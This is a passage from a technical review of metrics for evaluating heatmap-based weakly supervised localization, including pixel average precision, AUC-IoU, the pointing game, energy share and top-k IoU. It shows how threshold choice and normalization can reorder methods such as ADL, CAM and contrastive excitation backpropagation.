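| ACoL | 74.64 | 73.50 | 1.14 |

ADL falls from first to last of these three methods. Its original lead over HaS was only 0.34 points, or about 20 of the 5,794 test images, so the two were practically tied. With τ chosen on the held-out images, ADL trails HaS by 1.95 points, or about 113 images. Its gap to ACoL is smaller and could be due to chance.

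The oracle scores still show that ADL's maps can produce boxes as good as HaS's. But the defence also assumes that users will have some labels to find the right τ. This ADL network still lost three points when its threshold was chosen using 1,000 labelled images. One possible reason is that ADL tends to make flatter maps, as Choe and colleagues observed. When many pixels have similar values, a small error in τ adds or removes a large part of the region. The held-out photographs also come from a different collection than the test photographs, so their best threshold may differ.

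The result may not hold for ADL in general. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the hyperparameters on the test images, choosing τ on the held-out images rather than the test images lowered ADL's score only from 76.63 to 76.21, and ADL stayed first of the three. It also stayed first, with 75.85, when they used RPN pseudo-boxes in place of the true boxes. Worse boxes are unlikely to give better thresholds as a rule, so the three-point loss probably comes more from one network than from the method. On ImageNet, choosing τ on the held-out images rather than the test images mostly made little difference.

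A single shared oracle threshold therefore usually inflates scores slightly, but the inflation can differ enough between networks to reverse a close ranking. Researchers who already have a held-out set can report the score at the τ tuned on it beside the oracle score. Readers would then see from the gap how much a method depends on knowing the right threshold.

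## Scores that do not depend on one threshold

Several scores avoid choosing a single τ. Some average over many thresholds, while others use only the map's peak, its total or its highest pixels. The table applies six of them to maps A and B, in which the object is the central 6 × 6 square of a 10 × 10 image. It uses the original maps, without shifting their minimum to zero. The fourth column shows whether a score can change when the map's values change but their order does not, as when every value is squared.

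| Score | A | B | Can change with the order fixed? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel average precision, one image at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | no | where a good threshold lies |
| Area under the IoU curve, τ from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.59 | yes | whether one τ suits every image |
| Box accuracy averaged over τ from 0 to 1, δ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | yes | whether one τ suits every image, and how far each IoU is from δ |
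| Pointing game | hit | hit | no | everything except the peak |
| Share of energy inside the box | 0.68 | 0.70 | yes | how much of the object the map covers |
| IoU of the top k pixels, k = 36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no | the order within the top k and below it |

The two maps tie on every score that depends only on how the pixels are ranked, because both rank every object pixel above every background pixel. Map B does better on the other three scores, and much better on two of them.

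### Pixel average precision

Pixel average precision (PxAP), which Choe and colleagues use where masks are available, treats each pixel as a separate prediction. At a threshold τ, precision is the share of the kept pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the threshold keeps:

PxPrec(τ) = |{s ≥ τ} ∩ {T = 1}| / |{s ≥ τ}|

PxRec(τ) = |{s ≥ τ} ∩ {T = 1}| / |{T = 1}|

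Here s is a pixel's normalized value, and T is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Lowering τ can only raise recall, usually at some cost in precision. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with the thresholds τₗ running from high to low:

PxAP = Σₗ PxPrec(τₗ) · (PxRec(τₗ) − PxRec(τₗ₋₁))

In the journal version of their study, Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all the images in a class, calculate PxAP for the class, and average over classes. This gives every class equal weight, but within a class, images with large objects still count for more because they supply more object pixels. PxAP also has no fixed baseline. A random ranking has a precision equal to the objects' share of the pixels, so it scores about 0.05 if objects fill 5% of the pixels and 0.44 if they fill 44%.

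Pooling makes the score depend on normalization. Suppose one method produces map A for one image and map B for another of the same class. The pooled set has 200 pixels, 72 of which belong to an object.

| τ | Pixels kept | Object pixels kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 52 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
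| 0.25 | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 72 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The first 72% of recall comes at a precision of 1.00 and the remaining 28% at 0.72, so PxAP is about 0.92. Within each map, every object pixel has a higher value than every background pixel. The score is still below 1 because the ring of background around B's object has a value of 0.3, which is higher than the 0.25 at the edge of A's object.

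Both maps have a maximum of 1, so these are the values after max normalization. Min-max normalization also gives 0.92. Dividing each map by its 90th percentile gives 1.00 instead. That percentile is 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, so the edge of A's object rises to 0.625 and the ring in B stays at 0.3. Subtracting the 45th percentile, as IVR does, also gives 1.00.

PxAP is independent of thresholding but not of normalization, although Choe and colleagues describe their evaluation as independent of both. In their results on CUB, CAM has the highest PxAP of the six methods under min-max normalization, and HaS is fifth. Under max normalization, CAM drops to fourth, behind CutMix, HaS and SPG. The averages across networks are within about two points of each other, except for ACoL's, but the change is larger with VGG alone. There, CutMix rises from 73.3 to 79.5 while CAM rises only from 75.4 to 76.2,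 so CutMix goes from 2.1 points behind CAM to 3.3 points ahead. Both normalizations keep the order of pixels within each image. If the trained networks were the same, as describing the change as post-processing implies, the whole difference comes from comparing pixels across images.

A scorer could avoid this by calculating PxAP for each image and averaging the results. Order-preserving changes to a map would then not affect the score, and the method that produced A and B would score 1.00. But a method whose maps all worked at the same threshold would also score 1.00, even though it is easier to use. Pooled PxAP can separate the two methods because it depends on whether a value of 0.3 means the same thing in every image, which normalization affects.

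### Averages over thresholds

Another approach is to keep IoU and average it over τ. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, the skin-lesion study described earlier, calls its version AUC-IoU, for the area under the curve of IoU against τ:

AUC-IoU = ∫ IoU(τ) dτ, from τ = 0.05 to τ = 0.95

The study estimates the integral from 19 evenly spaced thresholds. For maps A and B, it can be calculated exactly by multiplying each IoU by the width of the range where it holds:

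- Map A: 0.05 × 0.360 + 0.15 × 1.000 + 0.15 × 0.444 + 0.55 × 0.111 = 0.30
- Map B: 0.05 × 0.360 + 0.20 × 0.563 + 0.30 × 1.000 + 0.35 × 0.444 = 0.59

This evaluation gives every threshold in the range equal weight, although the study calls it threshold-free. Apart from a constant factor, AUC-IoU is the average IoU over all τ between 0.05 and 0.95. Map B scores higher because a wide gap in the middle of that range separates its object values from its background values. Map A is better for someone who always uses a threshold of 0.2.

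Changing a map's values without changing their order can reverse the result. Suppose map A's two middle levels rise from 0.4 and 0.25 to 0.8 and 0.6. Every pixel keeps its rank, but thresholding now gives the correct 6 × 6 region at every threshold from just above 0.1 to 0.6. A's AUC-IoU rises from 0.30 to 0.62, above B's score.

The largest gain comes from making the map binary. If a researcher cuts map A at 0.2 and submits the resulting mask as the heatmap, the mask's IoU is 1.0 at every threshold in the range. Its AUC-IoU is 0.90, three times that of map A. So a well-chosen cutoff still raises AUC-IoU if someone applies it before scoring. This may have helped LIME, whose output in the skin-lesion study was probably already a mask. LIME ranks second of seven on AUC-IoU, but was fourth at τ = 0.3.

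### A missing division

The mask scores 0.90 instead of 1.00 because the integral covers a range of 0.9 and the study does not divide by that width. A map with the same IoU at every threshold therefore has an AUC-IoU 10% below its IoU.

The study reports an IoU of 0.1565 for LIME at each threshold and an AUC-IoU of 0.1409, which is 0.9 × 0.1565. Its results table lists a relative difference of −10.0% between the two at τ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Dividing the AUC-IoU by 0.9 would make the difference zero.

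The missing factor is the same for every method, so it does not affect their order on AUC-IoU or the ratios between their scores, such as XRAI's 31% lead over LIME. But the study measures threshold bias by comparing AUC-IoU with the IoU at one threshold, and the missing factor distorts every such comparison. For example, Grad-CAM's AUC-IoU of 0.1146 appears to be 9.5% below its IoU at τ = 0.5. Dividing it by 0.9 gives 0.1273, which is 0.6% above that IoU.

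The significance tests have the same problem. The study compares AUC-IoU with the IoU at each of the 19 thresholds for all seven methods and finds all 133 differences significant. If LIME's IoU is the same at every threshold, its 19 differences come only from the missing division.

The tests between methods are more informative, because the factor cancels out. XRAI's lead over every other method is significant. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad IG do not differ significantly (p = 0.16), and neither do Blur IG and Guided IG (p = 0.07). The order within each of these pairs had reversed between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7.

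### Averaging box accuracy

*Region-CAM* applies the same idea to boxes, averaging localization accuracy over thresholds from 0 to 1. If the class is given, the score is:

average BoxAcc(δ) = (1/K) Σₖ BoxAcc(τₖ, δ)

For a single image, the score is the share of the K thresholds at which the box passes. At δ = 0.5, map A passes at thresholds from just above 0.1 to 0.25 and scores 0.15, while map B passes from just above 0.1 to 0.6 and scores 0.50.

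The average doesn't show whether the passing thresholds are the same from image to image. In the earlier example with four images, method P drew correct boxes over ranges that were 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 wide, and method Q drew them over the same 0.15-wide range on every image. P has the higher average over τ, 16.25% against Q's 15%, but at the best shared threshold P gets three images right and Q gets all four. A user with one threshold to set would therefore prefer Q.

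Averaging over thresholds also favours maps with even values inside the object, such as Region-CAM's. In the sweep on PASCAL VOC, Region-CAM leads LayerCAM by 6.1 points of IoU when each method has its best threshold and by 11.8 points averaged over all thresholds. The 6.1-point lead is better evidence about the shape of the regions, because the average also reflects how slowly they shrink as the threshold rises.

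### The pointing game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, a test that needs no region. The scorer finds the highest point of the heatmap for a given class and counts a hit if that point lies on any object of that class. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, calculated for each class and then averaged.

The highest point stays the highest under any rescaling that preserves order, so normalization doesn't affect the score. The rest of the map doesn't affect it either, so a map with one bright pixel on a bird's eye scores the same as a perfect outline of the bird. If many pixels tie for the maximum, as in a binary mask, the score depends on which one the software returns. Common array libraries return the first in reading order, which would be on the top edge of the region.

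The pointing game is easy when objects are large and central. On PASCAL VOC 2007, always pointing at the middle of the image scores 69.5%. That is higher than one of the tested methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 68.1% with CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on difficult images, where the class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another class is present. Pointing at the middle scores 42.6% on those. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, it scores 27.7% overall and 19.4% on the difficult images.

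The resolution of the map also limits the score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that after smooth enlargement, the peak of a coarse map always lies at the centre of one of its cells. An object narrower than a cell can fall between two centres, and then no heatmap method can hit it. They estimate that an object needs to span about two cells in each direction, or four cells in all, to be safe:

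cells covered = object's share of the image × number of cells

Four cells cover about 8% of the image on a 7 × 7 map and about 2% on a 14 × 14 map. In the experiments, adding a finer layer raised pointing accuracy by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. The benefit disappeared between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the estimate. A difference in score between a method that uses the last layer and one that uses an earlier layer may therefore reflect their grids more than how they weight the evidence.

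Zhang and colleagues extended every object by 15 pixels because CAM's maps were coarse, only 7 cells across on the shorter side. They resized images to 224 pixels on that side, so each cell was 32 pixels wide. If the margin applies at that size, it adds 30 pixels to an object's width and height, so even a tiny object contains a cell centre. However, near misses then count as hits. A 10 × 10 pixel object becomes a 40 × 40 pixel target, with sixteen times the area.

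### The share of energy inside the box

A score between the two extremes uses all the values but still needs no cutoff. It divides the positive values inside the annotated region by all the positive values in the map:

energy share = Σ_inside max(s, 0) / Σ_all max(s, 0)

The measure has several names. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call it the energy-based pointing game, *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls it relevance mass accuracy, and *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) calls it all saliency precision. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the share outside the region, which is 1 minus this measure.

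Map A has 13.8 of its total of 20.2 inside the object, or 0.68. Map B has 28 of 40, or 0.70. Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change its score, but other rescaling does, and it can reverse this order:

| Change to the values | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Subtract the minimum | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Square every value | 0.92 | 0.89 |

A single low outlier has a larger effect. If one corner pixel of map A is −1, as in the earlier normalization example, the formula sets it to zero and the score is 0.69. If the scorer first subtracts the minimum, every other pixel rises by 1 and the score drops to 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a uniform map.

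The energy share drops when heat falls outside the object, but it doesn't depend on how much of the object the map covers. A map with all its heat on one pixel of the object scores 1.0. Erasing everything outside the mask also gives any map a score of 1.0. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* does this deliberately to create a reference with no false attributions.

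The score also rises with the size of the object, because a uniform map scores the object's share of the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by that share, and call the result lift. A uniform map then scores 1 whatever the object's size. The highest possible lift still depends on size, which limits their claim that lift is comparable across datasets with very different targets. This maximum is 1 divided by the object's share, or about 30 for a brain tumour of average size in their data (3.3% of the scan) and about 2.3 for an average region in the photographs (44%). With a single layer, their method has a lift of 2.19 on the scans and 1.72 on the photographs. The lift on the scans is higher, but it is a small fraction of the maximum, while the lift on the photographs is about three quarters of it.

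Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, report the energy share beside a second measure that is easy to mistake for a threshold-free score. It is the overlap between the annotated box and all the pixels with positive values:

overlap = (positive pixels inside the box) / (pixels in the box + positive pixels outside it)

This is an ordinary IoU with the threshold at zero. It gives a barely positive pixel the same weight as the peak. Maps A and B are positive everywhere, so both score 0.36.

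Wang and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,500 ImageNet images with a standard ResNet50. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the second-highest overlap (0.35) but the lowest energy share (0.46). SmoothGrad had the highest energy share (0.55) and an overlap of 0.34. Seven of the eight methods have overlaps between 0.33 and 0.35, so ranking second on overlap means little. The energy shares vary more, from 0.46 to 0.55.

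### The top k pixels

Under the rule described earlier, the scorer keeps as many of the highest-valued pixels as the object contains. Precision and recall are then equal, because both divide the number of correct pixels by the same total. The score therefore corresponds to one point on the precision-recall curve that PxAP summarizes.

Two maps can have the same IoU at one threshold and still rank the object's pixels very differently. Suppose each map places 30 of the object's 36 pixels in its top 36, which gives both an IoU of 30/42, or 0.71. In the first map, the six missing pixels rank immediately after the top 36, so a slightly lower threshold would recover them. In the second, they rank last in the image, so recovering them would mean keeping every pixel. PxAP is higher for the first map if both maps order their top 36 pixels the same way.

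*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* uses a fixed quantile instead of the object's size and reports only precision, the share of the kept pixels that lie inside the annotated region. This score also depends only on the order of the pixel values, but the quantile must still be chosen, and the score doesn't penalize a kept region for being too small. If the quantile keeps 16 pixels, maps A and B both have perfect precision but cover only 44% of the object. The study also reports the energy share to describe the rest of the map.

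### Methods that point well and fit boxes badly

These scores can disagree strongly because they measure different things. The clearest example is their disagreement over contrastive excitation backpropagation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with the pointing game. Plain excitation backpropagation makes a map for a class such as "elephant". The contrastive version also makes a map for "not elephant", subtracts it from the first, and keeps the positive values. This removes areas that count as evidence for both, such as a zebra standing beside the elephant.

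Fong and Vedaldi later compared seven methods on about 20,000 COCO images. The table lists their pointing results alongside the same methods' ImageNet box errors under the mean rule, which thresholds each map at a multiple of its mean. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Pointing, all images | Pointing, difficult images | Box error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 50.95 | 41.99 | 57.0 |
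| Occlusion | 44.50 | 36.45 | 48.6 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 41.78 | 32.73 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 30.59 | 47.5 |
| Mask | 37.49 | 30.64 | 43.2 |
| Gradient | 36.40 | 28.21 | 41.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 32.68 | 26.16 | 42.0 |
| Centre of the image | 27.93 | 17.86 | – |

The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation is the best method at pointing, by more than six points, and the worst at boxes, by more than eight. In 16 of the 21 pairs of methods, the method that is better at pointing over all images has the worse box error. Only plain excitation backpropagation does well on both.

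Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each task requires. The subtraction helps tell one class from another, which is needed for pointing in a crowded scene. But it tends to leave only the most distinctive part of an object, and a box around a dominant object has to cover all of it. The best threshold for the contrastive maps is consistent with this explanation. It was zero times the mean, the lowest multiple they tried, which suggests that higher thresholds made the regions too small.

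The two columns also come from different images, and COCO's are more crowded than ImageNet's, which may explain some of the reversal. It probably isn't the only cause, because pointing accuracy and IoU also rank methods differently on the same images. In the earlier PASCAL VOC results, Grad-CAM++ had the highest IoU at three thresholds but lower pointing accuracy than the two-layer SVD-Fusion map.

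### Choosing a threshold for use

A heatmap's peak is enough to show someone where to look. But measuring a lesion, cropping an object or labeling pixels to train another network requires a region, so the user has to apply a threshold to the map. *Region-CAM* describes this step as a simple threshold comparison, both for locating objects and for making training labels.

Bency, Kwon and colleagues (2016), in *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps*, criticized a previous system for predicting one point per object, which doesn't show the object's extent or separate several objects of the same class. Their own method produces boxes from a heatmap, using a threshold for each class that they set on a small validation set.

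A high PxAP doesn't supply that threshold. Choe and colleagues prefer precision and recall to a single IoU partly because users can choose the point on the curve that suits them. In the pooled example, τ = 0.4 keeps no background but misses 28% of the object pixels, while τ = 0.25 keeps all of both objects and some background. The published average includes neither the curve nor the thresholds along it, so a reader needs both from the paper to make that choice.

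*NormLift* (2026) finds named categories in 3D scenes. One of its scores measures whether the peak for a category falls inside the true mask, which needs no cutoff. Mean IoU does need one, because the same maps must first be turned into masks. The study keeps a pixel if its value for the category is more than 0.02 above its highest value for any of eight generic terms, such as "wall", "floor" and "object".

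Comparing each pixel with those terms adapts the cutoff to the image, and adding the same amount to all the maps would not change the masks. But the margin of 0.02 is still a threshold, and its strictness depends on the scale of the values. If one method's values were twice as spread out as another's, the same margin would be half as strict for the first method. *NormLift* applies the margin to all three methods it compares, which treats them alike only if their values have a similar spread.
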